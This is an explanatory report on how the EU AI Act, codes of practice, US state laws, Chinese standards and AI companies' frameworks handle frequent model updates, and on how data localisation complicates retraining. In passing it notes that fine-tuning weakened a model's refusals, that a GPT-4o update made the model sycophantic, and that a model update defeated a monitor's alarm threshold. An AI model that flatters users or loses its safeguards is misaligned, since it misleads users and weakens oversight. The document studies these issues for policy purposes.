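The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models. A high-risk system is a product with a sensitive use, such as ranking job applicants, or a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data, documentation and human oversight.

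A substantial modification legally makes a system new, so it needs a new conformity assessment. In Schnurr's summary of the Act, this is a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, providers do not have to repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect.

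The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it in the initial conformity assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation, and if the system stays within the limits set at that stage. A provider could therefore plan monthly retraining, state how far accuracy may move for each group of applicants, and retrain without a new assessment as long as the results stay within those limits.

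Providers therefore choose how much to include in the first assessment. A narrow plan takes less work to write than a broad one, but it covers fewer updates, so many later ones may count as substantial modifications. If an assessor accepts a very broad plan, large changes could go through without another review, and the provider would not need to split them into smaller ones.

Schnurr uses a hiring tool to show how hard it is to distinguish routine maintenance from a substantial modification. A company might retrain the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its performance between demographic groups. It might adjust the scoring weights through a settings page, without changing any code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate. Each change could fall into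 either category, depending on what the first assessment anticipated.

The definition has no minimum size, so a small change can be substantial if it affects compliance. Splitting an update into smaller ones should therefore be less useful than under a numerical threshold. However, Schnurr's summary refers to "a change" in the singular, which leaves open whether an authority would add together twelve unplanned changes that each had a negligible effect. Comparing the current system with the one originally assessed would be the natural way to catch them, because the law already uses the initial assessment as its reference point.

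A planned change to one AI system can cause problems in another that hasn't changed. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The risk system's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate. The alarm system now receives scores that mean something different from the ones it was tested on. It may perform worse as a result, making the combination less safe even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Shire and Kim measured a similar failure when a model update moved a monitor's scores past a fixed alarm threshold.

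In June 2026 the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the Act, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those that already exist for medical software, and a catalogue that covers changes to system prompts, filters and human oversight as well as to weights. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from predictable rules, gave support or input to his institute's project, but regulators would need to answer the same questions anyway.

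The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

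Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that, under the Omnibus, the rules will cover systems already in service before those dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards, though the position of public authorities is less clear. A provider with an older system therefore has a reason to make small changes rather than large redesigns.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, follow a different timetable. Their providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market.

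The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run until it is retired. Any later development by the provider "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". A provider can therefore fine-tune a model every week without creating a new one under the guidelines.

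The provider must still keep the technical documentation current. If the model is in the top category, general-purpose models with systemic risk, the provider must also continuously assess and reduce that risk. The Commission expects ongoing checks, with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Because the duty is continuous, a provider cannot avoid it by making each update small, but the guidelines do not specify how much testing a small update needs.

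A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses training compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's analysis, confirms that this threshold never applies to the original provider's own fine-tuning. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as a high one that only exceptional modifications will meet.

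For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. Suppose a software company fine-tunes the model twelve times, each time using 3% of the original compute. Each run is far below the threshold, but together they use 36% of the original compute, which exceeds it. In its passages on the threshold, the Commission refers to "the modification" and does not explain whether to add successive ones. Adding them would fit the purpose of the rule better, since the final model has received all the training. It would also be unclear how to count if one company used 20% of the original compute and sold the result, and a second company used another 20%.

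Customers often fine-tune through an API without holding the weights. The Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so in some of these cases the original provider might be responsible.

Compute is easy to count but is a poor measure of safety. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, a small amount of harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals, and other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by adding very few weights. Both changes would use far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and says its approach may change. Its guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

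Another compute threshold is harder to avoid by splitting an update into smaller ones. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk once the total compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission expects providers below that threshold to track their total throughout the model's life. If a model starts at 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations and each fine-tune adds 5 × 10²², the eleventh fine-tune takes the total over the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A company that has planned and budgeted for twelve such fine-tunes may therefore have to notify the Commission before it runs the first.

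A fixed threshold also covers more models as training budgets grow. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced.

### The Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out two levels of checking. In the lighter one, signatories run evaluations, which may be fully automated, at trigger points they choose and justify. The trigger points may depend on "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Affordances are what a model has the means to do, for example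 because it can use a web browser.

In a full assessment, signatories identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. They do this before first placing the model on the market and again when certain conditions arise. They can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

In the Model Report, a signatory explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. Examples include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or behaviour, access to new tools, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the original tests were unreliable. If the signatory deliberately makes such a change,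 it must finish the full assessment and the new report before releasing the change.

On paper, these rules deal fairly well with splitting a large update into small ones. They depend on whether the explanation in the last report still holds, so a provider should compare the current version with the one that report covered. Twelve small changes can together undermine the explanation even if none does so alone. But the rules set no numerical threshold for "materially", and a slow decline gives nobody grounds to act unless the provider also tests against a fixed baseline.

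Even if no other trigger applies, the Code requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on each of their most capable models on the market. A signatory can skip a report if the model's capabilities, behaviour and affordances have not changed since the last one, if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk.

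A company that releases flagship models as often as Anthropic did in 2026 will often have a more capable one due within a month, so it could often use this rule's second exception. The safety loss may be small, because the new model needs its own assessment and report. The loss would be greater if the company treated the next release as another version of the same model and judged the change immaterial.

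The "similarly safe or safer" category is the nearest thing in the Code to a fast lane for minor versions. It lets a signatory omit outside evaluations, the six-monthly report and the public summary. The provider compares the version with a "safe reference model" and must meet three conditions for each risk:

- It foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The version's scores on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities are "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
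- It knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The provider can disregard a minor capability gain that does not materially raise the risk. It must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, and a small, noisy benchmark would need a wider margin than a large one.

The Code seems to prevent a provider from using each version as the reference for the next, which would make every step look negligible. A safe reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with its report received by the AI Office. A version that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled an older one apparently cannot become a reference, so all twelve versions would have to resemble the same fully assessed model. The older models that qualify by date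 alone are of little use as references for today's flagship models, which have much higher scores.

The AI Office must also be able to read the reports it receives. Signatories submit an updated report within five business days of approving it internally, or up to 15 business days later if they have sent an interim report and the Office considers them to be acting in good faith. If 5 to 15 providers each updated one report a month, the Office would receive 60 to 180 updated reports a year. The Code's chairs wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, partly because they thought it had too few people with the right technical skills.

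Signatories must also reassess the Framework, their overall policy for managing systemic risk, at least every 12 months and sooner if they expect it to become inadequate. The reassessment covers the company's procedures, including its choice of trigger points, rather than a particular model version.

### California, New York and Illinois

Releases are the main trigger under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any role for outside evaluators.

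SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to need a report. A company can choose a test that fits its own models, and outsiders can criticise the choice, but two companies can treat the same kind of update differently. A company that compares each version only with its predecessor could make large changes over a year without writing a report.

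The developer's own wording then has some legal force, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its framework. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the criterion general, since vague promises are harder to enforce. The law also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

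The missing definition makes accusations harder to judge. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has claimed that reports are missing for SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. To decide whether a missing report breaks SB 53, an investigator would have to establish whether the release was a new frontier model, a substantially modified one or a smaller update. Without a legal definition, the investigator would probably start with the company's own criterion.

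New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so a similar dispute over small updates is likely there. Illinois's SB 315 instead uses a fixed schedule of annual audits. If a model is updated monthly and the auditor examines only the version in use that week, the public might learn little from the audit. The public would learn more if the auditor sampled the year's updates and checked how the company had decided which ones to assess.

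### How three companies decide when to reassess

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind once timed new evaluations partly by growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for one at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the trigger at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and related improvements.

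Increases in effective compute compound, so small updates soon amount to a large one if the company measures from its last assessment. A single update that raises effective compute by 20% is far below a fourfold increase, but eight such updates multiply it by 1.2⁸, or about 4.3. The time limits covered improvements that use little compute. Later versions of the frameworks rely more on judgement.

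| Framework | Version and date | When the company reassesses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months, plus further discussion when a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Each new frontier model; updates with an unexpectedly large capability gain; changes in deployment that make earlier reports inapplicable |
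| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3, 22 September 2025 | First outside release of a new frontier model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance |

Anthropic's policy is the hardest of the three to avoid by splitting an update into smaller ones, because it is the only one that sets a fixed interval for its main risk document, the Risk Report. That report can still arrive months after an update reaches users. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules can require an assessment before release, but only if staff recognise that an update is important. For OpenAI this is circular, because the company has to test an update to discover an unexpected capability gain. Cheap automated tests on every update would largely solve this problem for capabilities the tests can measure.

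These triggers also focus on capability. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model sycophantic without any large gain in dangerous skills, so it probably would not have met a capability trigger. The Code is broader because it also counts a material change in behaviour.

### Twelve fine-tunes in one year

Suppose a large company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, sells it in the EU and the United States, and releases a fine-tuned version at the end of each month. Each fine-tune uses 0.5% of the original compute, for a total of 6% over a year. The launch version scores 40 on a test of hacking ability, and each update adds 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from noise. In its original Model Report, the company justified the risk on the ground that the score was below 50.

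| Regime | Likely minimum over the year | Where the answer is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Continuous risk assessment and current documentation, but no new model | How much testing each fine-tune needs |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Lighter tests at chosen points, and a full assessment and updated report every six months | Which fine-tune makes the total change material |
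| California, SB 53 | Annual framework review and periodic summaries on internal use; perhaps no new transparency report | Whether small changes add up to a substantial modification |
| New York, RAISE Act | Duties similar to California's from 1 January 2027 | Much the same question |
| Illinois, SB 315 | One audit | How many of the twelve versions the auditor examines |
| Anthropic's policy | Two to four Risk Reports | When a version is significantly more capable |
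| OpenAI's framework | Perhaps no new full assessment | Whether a slow, expected gain ever counts |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Perhaps no new full assessment | Whether the company measures gains from launch or from the previous version |

At six months the score is 46. Under the Code, the company must now carry out a full assessment if the model is still among its most capable, and a comparison with the launch version may reveal the 6-point rise. The company could accept this score because it is below the absolute limit of 50, and use the sixth version as its new reference. By the end of the year the score would have risen another 6 points, to 52. A company that looked only at the change since its last report might accept this rise too. But the tenth version reaches the absolute limit, so the company should do a full assessment before releasing it.

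That requires the company to have written the limit into its report. If the report described the model only as having "limited" hacking ability, it would not be obvious when the explanation failed. The company could also honestly defend each release, because its test showed no clear difference from the month before.

In California, the company might never publish a new report if its framework compares each version only with the one before it. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, the total rise of 12 points would be much harder to dismiss. The law lets the company set the criterion, and the undefined term doesn't indicate which comparison is right.

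If a business builds a hiring tool on this model and its software calls an alias, the tool receives all twelve changes even if the business changes nothing itself. From 2 December 2027, the business would have to know whether any of them affected the tool's compliance. It could control when the model changes by pinning a snapshot until it had tested the next one. If the tool was already in service before that date, the high-risk rules would apply only after a significant change in its design. Each fine-tune on its own may not count as significant, so if authorities never consider them together, the tool could remain outside the rules for years even as the model inside it changed greatly.

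## How data localisation multiplies the work

The company in that example used the same weights everywhere. That becomes harder if it trains on what its users type, because they live under different data laws. If some of the data cannot leave a country, one monthly update may turn into several, each with its own training run, tests and records.

### Storage duties and transfer restrictions

A storage duty requires a company to keep certain data inside a country, while a transfer restriction lets the data leave only on certain conditions. The difference matters for training because a company can meet a simple storage duty by keeping one copy in the country and sending another abroad, whereas a transfer restriction may not require a local server at all.

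The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, published by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), reproduces the relevant chapter. Personal data can go to any country whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate. Otherwise a company needs a safeguard, such as standard contractual clauses, which it can use without asking a regulator each time. One of the chapter's exceptions is for a company's "compelling legitimate interests", but it covers only transfers that are "not repetitive" and concern a limited number of people, so a provider that exports conversations every month can't rely on it.

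China's rules for exporting personal data depend on how many people the data describes. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), most companies can export non-sensitive personal data on up to 100,000 people a year without an official procedure. For 100,000 to 1 million people, they need a standard contract with the foreign recipient or a certification. For 1 million or more, or 10,000 or more if the data is sensitive, they need a government security assessment, the result of which is valid for three years. Operators of critical infrastructure need the assessment whatever the number, unless an exemption applies.

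The count starts again every 1 January. Suppose a provider exports conversations from 90,000 new users each month, none of them sensitive. The provider is exempt in January, needs a contract or certification in February, when the total reaches 180,000, and needs an assessment in December, when it reaches 1.08 million. If the provider exported data on the same 90,000 people every month, the total would apparently stay at 90,000, because the limits are on the number of people. So updating a model more often doesn't by itself use up the allowance. A chatbot provider is likely to reach the sensitive-data limit sooner, since people ask chatbots about their health and money.

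India will have both kinds of rule. The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, issued by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, generally allow transfers abroad, subject to requirements the government may set. A stricter rule applies to "significant data fiduciaries", organisations the government designates for reasons such as the volume and sensitivity of their data. They will have to keep in India any personal data the government specifies, along with traffic data about its movement.

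According to Mondaq's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Under India's DPDP Act* (2026), the transfer rules should take effect on 13 May 2027, and stricter rules for particular sectors, such as the central bank's, will continue to apply. As of January 2026, the government had not yet designated any of the companies that a ban on data exports would bind, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *India's New Privacy Law Is Here*. Companies therefore knew how a ban would work, but not whether it would bind them or what data it would cover.

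Russia's law is the closest of the four to a general storage duty. B1's *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025), a law firm's note, compares the old and new wording. The law used to require companies to collect and store citizens' data using databases in Russia. Since 1 July 2025 it has instead banned them from using foreign databases for those steps, with exceptions for matters such as court cases and journalism.

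Under the old wording, lawyers agreed that a company could hold a second copy abroad once it had stored the data in Russia. B1 thought the new wording put this in doubt, and another firm, EPAM, warned in *Localisation of Personal Data and Special Categories of Data Subjects* (2025) that the authorities might treat it as an almost complete ban on foreign servers. Both firms were writing before the change took effect. If the new wording still allows a copy abroad, a provider could train a model on it there, but otherwise it would have to train in Russia or leave the data out.

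### One retraining cycle

Suppose an American company retrains a writing assistant every month on conversations from several countries. Personal data can cross a border when the company collects the conversations, filters them, pays people to label some of them, trains the model, tests it or keeps logs of its use.

| Stage | What may cross a border | Work in every cycle | Work that lasts longer |
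|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Conversations sent to a foreign server | Recording consent and opt-outs | Transfer contract, local database |
| Filtering | Nothing, if done locally | Removing opted-out users and harmful text | Filter software and rules |
| Labelling | Text that foreign contractors read | Checking a sample of the labels | Contract with the labelling company |
| Training | Data sent to the training site, or weights sent back | Recording which data the run used | Servers |
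| Testing | Real conversations used as test cases | Running and scoring the tests | Stored test sets |
| Logging | Logs that foreign staff read | Recording the version behind each output | Access and retention rules |

Labelling can also involve a data transfer. If the American company sends German conversations on to a contractor in a third country, the GDPR treats this as an onward transfer, which has to meet the same conditions as the original one. China's regulator explained in *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问* (2022), a set of answers to journalists, that data stored in China counts as exported if a person or organisation abroad can access it. So if a labeller in Manila reads a conversation on a server in Beijing, that conversation has been exported, even though the file hasn't moved.

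Most of the legal agreements last through many updates. A standard contract or a three-year assessment can cover every monthly transfer of the same kind, but may have to be redone if the company's plans change. China's *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022), the measures that introduced the security assessment, require companies to examine why and how the foreign recipient will process the data. Kankanews (2022) reports that a company must apply again if circumstances affecting the security of the exported data change while an assessment is valid. A company that had exported conversations only to answer users would probably need a new assessment before training on them, but not before each later round of the same training.

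India's designated organisations will instead have to assess the impact of their data processing and undergo an audit each year. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports a government order clarifying the audit. Like other reviews scheduled by the calendar, these don't become more frequent when models are updated faster.

The recurring work does grow. If a territory needs F hours of legal and data work a year however often the model changes, and V hours for each update, the total for n updates is

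hours = F + nV

If, for illustration, F is 300 hours and V is 20 hours, monthly updates take 540 hours of work a year and weekly updates take 1,340. Moving from monthly to weekly multiplies the number of updates by 4.3 but the work by only 2.5. Across five such territories, the totals are 2,700 and 6,700 hours a year.

### Three ways to train

The simplest design is to send all the data to one training site, so that the provider has one global model and one set of weights to test. The provider needs a legal basis for exporting data from each territory, and it has to leave out any data it cannot export. Without that data, the model may be worse at local languages or slower to recognise a local kind of fraud. The provider can still offer the model to the people whose data it left out, because the rules apply to personal data and not to where a model comes from. It may need to run the model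 on local servers, since requests can also contain personal data.

A provider can instead train a regional version in each territory. It would normally copy the same base model to every site and fine-tune it there on local conversations, since repeating pretraining would cost far more. The raw data stays in its territory, but each site needs its own training hardware and staff. China's standard for generative AI services also requires providers to isolate training systems from those that serve users, so a site there needs two separate environments.

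The regional weights may also contain personal data. According to *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course on secure AI, a model can memorise details about individuals, and data protection rules may apply to the model itself unless the developer can show that nobody can extract those details. If the rules do apply, sending regional weights to headquarters for testing could count as exporting personal data.

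The third design is federated learning, in which sites send changes to the model instead of the data. It works as follows:

1. A central server sends the current weights, w, to every site.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a short time.
3. Site k sends back Δₖ, the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the differences, giving more influence to sites with more data, and adds the average to the global weights.
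5. The server sends out the new weights and the process repeats, often for many rounds.

In symbols, one round is

w_new = w + Σ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

where nₖ is the number of training examples at site k and n is the total for all sites. The result is a single global model that has learned from every region. The cost is a great deal of traffic. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If five sites each sent a full set of changes in 100 rounds, they would upload 70 terabytes. Training only a small added set of weights would reduce this enormously.

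Federated learning doesn't fully hide the data. Someone who sees a site's changes to the model can sometimes reconstruct parts of what the site trained on, especially if it used few examples. Secure aggregation addresses this by revealing only the sites' combined changes to the server.

For example, suppose three sites want to change one weight by 4, 7 and −2. Each pair of sites secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Sites A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 30. A sends 4 + 50 − 20 = 34, B sends 7 − 50 + 30 = −13, and C sends −2 + 20 − 30 = −12. None of these numbers reveals the original change, but the random numbers cancel in the sum, so 34 − 13 − 12 gives 9, the same as 4 + 7 − 2.

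The same secrecy also hides a bad contribution. Suppose four of five equally weighted sites each send a change of 0.02 to one model weight, and the fifth sends 0.5. The outlier would be obvious if the server received each number separately. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, 0.58, which is also what it would receive if all five sites sent 0.116. The fifth site need not be malicious. Its staff might have mislabelled a batch of refusals, or its filter might have stopped working.

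The sites can use cryptography to prove that their changes are below a size limit without revealing them. This would detect the oversized change of 0.5, but not a harmful change of ordinary size. The provider can still test the combined model, but a failed test doesn't identify the site responsible. To find it, the provider might have to repeat the training up to five times, leaving out a different site each time. A provider that updates its model every five hours would have little time for that.

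### From 12 versions to 60

Monthly updates to one global model produce 12 versions a year to assess, and with five regional variants the total is 60. If each version needed a full 28-day test, testing all 60 would take 1,680 days of work, enough to need five teams instead of one. The number of false alarms grows in the same way, and so does monitoring work, since staff may have to reset alarm thresholds for each variant after each update.

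| Design | Model versions a year | Regional data checks a year | Main weakness for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training site | 12 | 60 | Some regions' data may be missing |
| Regional versions | 60 | 60 | Each version can behave differently |
| Federated learning | 12 | 60 | Bad contributions are hard to trace |

The table assumes monthly updates and five territories that each supply data. Using one global model reduces the number of model tests, but not the checks on consent, deletions and data quality in each territory.

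Shared test results can bring the 60 down. Suppose a fraction S of a full test gives a result that holds for every variant, and the provider has to repeat the rest for each one. With five variants and monthly updates, the yearly work, measured in full tests, is

12 × [S + 5(1 − S)]

This is 60 if nothing can be shared, 36 if half can be, and 16.8 if 90% can be.

How much testing the provider can share across regions depends on how the variants differ. If they have the same weights and differ only in system prompts and filters, the provider could test the model's underlying knowledge of dangerous chemistry once, without filters. It would still have to test in each region whether the finished product reveals that knowledge. If each region has its own fine-tune, sharing results is riskier, because fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in experiments by Qi and colleagues.

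A provider could find out by running the same tests on all five variants for several months. If the results never differed by more than chance would explain, it could run the expensive tests on one variant a month, in rotation, and cheap automated tests on all of them. Each variant would then get the expensive tests every five months. This is a reasonable saving for a risk that develops slowly, but a fault confined to one region could go unnoticed for most of those five months.

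These counts are illustrative. They don't show how much localisation adds to the cost of an update, because the laws impose duties without estimating how long they take. A provider could measure this by recording the hours of legal, data and testing work for each release before and after it added a region, and again after it changed how often it updates. Until providers publish such figures, the claim that more frequent updates make localisation much more expensive is plausible but unmeasured. The fixed costs of servers and contracts might exceed the recurring ones.

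### Tests and logs that cannot leave

Some of the best test cases are real conversations in which a model went wrong. If such a conversation has to stay in one country, the provider can install the new checkpoint on a server there, run the test locally and send back only the scores. This requires trusting the local site with the model's weights, which companies guard closely. It also makes failures harder to investigate. An engineer abroad may learn that the model failed 12 of 500 cases without being able to read any of them, so the site needs local staff who can diagnose the fault or write an artificial example that reproduces it.

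Splitting the logs also makes rare faults harder to notice. Suppose an update causes ten similar incidents in a week, spread evenly over five regions, and staff investigate once they see five. A central team would investigate, but each regional team would see only two incidents and do nothing. The regions can avoid this by sharing incident counts by type and model version, without the conversations, as long as the counts are general enough not to identify anyone.

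Cloud customers have a similar problem, because a provider's promise about where it stores data may not cover where it processes that data. A company that fine-tunes a model through a cloud service should check separately where the training files and finished weights are kept, where the training runs, where abuse monitoring takes place, and where the people who review flagged conversations work. Under the Chinese regulator's definition, a log stored in China counts as exported if a foreign reviewer can open it. The company also needs to know whether the provider's promises still apply when the provider moves it to a new model.

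Mondaq's *DPDP Act And AI* advises foreign companies to list every flow of Indian personal data through their AI systems before May 2027, including training material, prompts, logs and outside suppliers' systems. Frequent updates can quickly make this list out of date, because a new labelling contractor or test set may add a flow it doesn't cover.

Regions may also end up on different versions. If a provider updates its model monthly but needs an extra three months for checks in one region, users there are always three versions behind. Safety fixes also reach them three months late, unless the provider can apply them through a filter. Meanwhile, attackers may learn about the weakness from the notes published with the fix elsewhere. The provider also has to maintain the old version's test results, monitors and staff guidance as long as anyone is using it.

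### China's rules after a model changes

China adds a registration procedure to its data rules. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the city of Guangzhou, describes the procedure for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Before launch, a company sends the provincial internet regulator a safety assessment, its labelling rules, lists of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also supplies test accounts with and without the added content filters, so officials can test the model on its own. The province reviews the documents and tests the model, and then the national regulator reviews both again.

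A business that calls an already approved model through an API follows a lighter procedure and doesn't submit a safety assessment. The guide mentions a duty to file changes but doesn't specify how much a model must change before the company has to file again. The published approvals also don't show how long a review takes. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2025) records only that the regulator released the filings for September and October 2025 together on 11 November.

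The national standard *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), in effect since 1 November 2025, is more specific. It requires providers to have a safety policy for updates and to repeat their own safety assessment after an "important" update, but it doesn't define "important". DeepSeek, which helped to draft the standard, has repeatedly changed the model behind a single API name, and it is unclear how many of those releases would count as important.

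An appendix contains a suggested method for the assessment. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, and software checks at least 1,000 answers. People also check at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. For each type of training data, such as text or images, they check at least 4,000 items. If the provider of a text model repeated all of this, it would have at least 5,600 items to check by hand. If it treated every monthly update as important, the total would be 67,200 a year, or 1,120 hours at one minute per item.

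The pass mark is not designed to detect small regressions. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks, so a model whose failure rate rose from 1% to 9% would still pass. The appendix does recommend updating the test questions at least monthly and the keyword list at least weekly, which helps the tests keep up with new problems.

For models that run on users' own devices, the standard requires providers to send safety updates when a device is online. After a major model update, providers must also repeatedly remind users who have not installed it.

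The standard also requires providers that train on what users type to have a record of each user's permission and to let users opt out within four clicks of the main screen. The suggested audit checks these records for at least 10% of the data or 1,000 items. A provider that trains on fresh conversations every month has to keep these records current all year.

### Deleted data and full retraining

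Frequent retraining can also help people whose data a model was trained on. Under the GDPR, a person can ask a company to erase their data. Deleting a conversation from a database is quick but leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the company later retrains the model from scratch without the conversation, the new version has learned nothing from it. Someone who asks at a random time waits on average about six months for the next run to start if the company retrains yearly, and about two weeks if it retrains monthly. Training and testing the new version add to that wait.

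This benefit depends on full retraining. Most fast updates, including Cursor's, continue from the previous weights, so even hundreds of them would not guarantee that a deleted user's influence had gone. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* describes a common compromise in which organisations retrain fully every month or year and make smaller updates in between. Researchers are also developing machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular examples without a full retrain, and the European Data Protection Board has asked companies to consider such techniques.

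Fully retraining a large language model every month would be far too expensive if it included pretraining. A cheaper option is to use users' conversations only for fine-tuning. For each update, the provider then repeats the fine-tuning from the original base model, leaving out the deleted conversations. Regional versions can reduce the work further, because a deletion request from Germany would affect only the European fine-tune.

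Even then, the data may survive in other places. India's rules will require companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, even if the user deletes their account. A provider would have to store those records but keep them out of the next training run. Old checkpoints are harder to deal with. Investigators need them to reproduce an incident and testers need them as a baseline, but each one may still contain data a user asked the company to erase.

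## Choosing how often to update

Every regional variant, legal record and safety test adds to the cost of an update, so a provider can save money by updating less often. But its users then spend longer with an outdated model, and any faults in it last longer. The best interval depends on whether the expense of updating or the harm from waiting grows faster.

### The case for updating quickly

A deployed model can become less useful even though its weights stay the same. Its knowledge stops at the date of its training data, users start asking for new things, and attackers find ways round its refusals. *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a post from the payments company Cash App, says the problem is worst for models that detect bad activity, because the people responsible adapt to avoid detection.

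*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulated this with small classifiers whose data changed partway through. On records of network traffic, a classifier that was never retrained was right only 28.7% of the time after the change, compared with 84.4% for one retrained on a fixed schedule. Since 28.7% is worse than guessing, the simulated change was drastic. Most chatbots probably lose accuracy less sharply as they age, and they can look up recent facts without changing their weights.

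Fast updating also reduces how long a safety fault stays in place. If updates ship every T days and each takes E days to check, a fault found at a random moment remains for T/2 + E days on average. That is 58 days with an update every 60 days and a 28-day test, but 6.5 days with weekly updates and a three-day test. A provider can also ship an urgent fix outside its schedule, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It therefore needs to be able to update quickly but does not need to update often, although a team that seldom releases anything may find that its emergency procedure no longer works.

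Another reason, according to Jackson and colleagues at Cursor, is that developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, where they can simulate a computer much better than they can simulate its user. Training on real use avoids this problem, and most users currently respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to arrive less often as agents take on longer tasks, so even Cursor may eventually do better with a longer update cycle.

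Providers also update quickly because their competitors do. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* argues that every week a company holds back, rivals can release something better and win its customers, investors and researchers. It adds that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

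### The case for waiting

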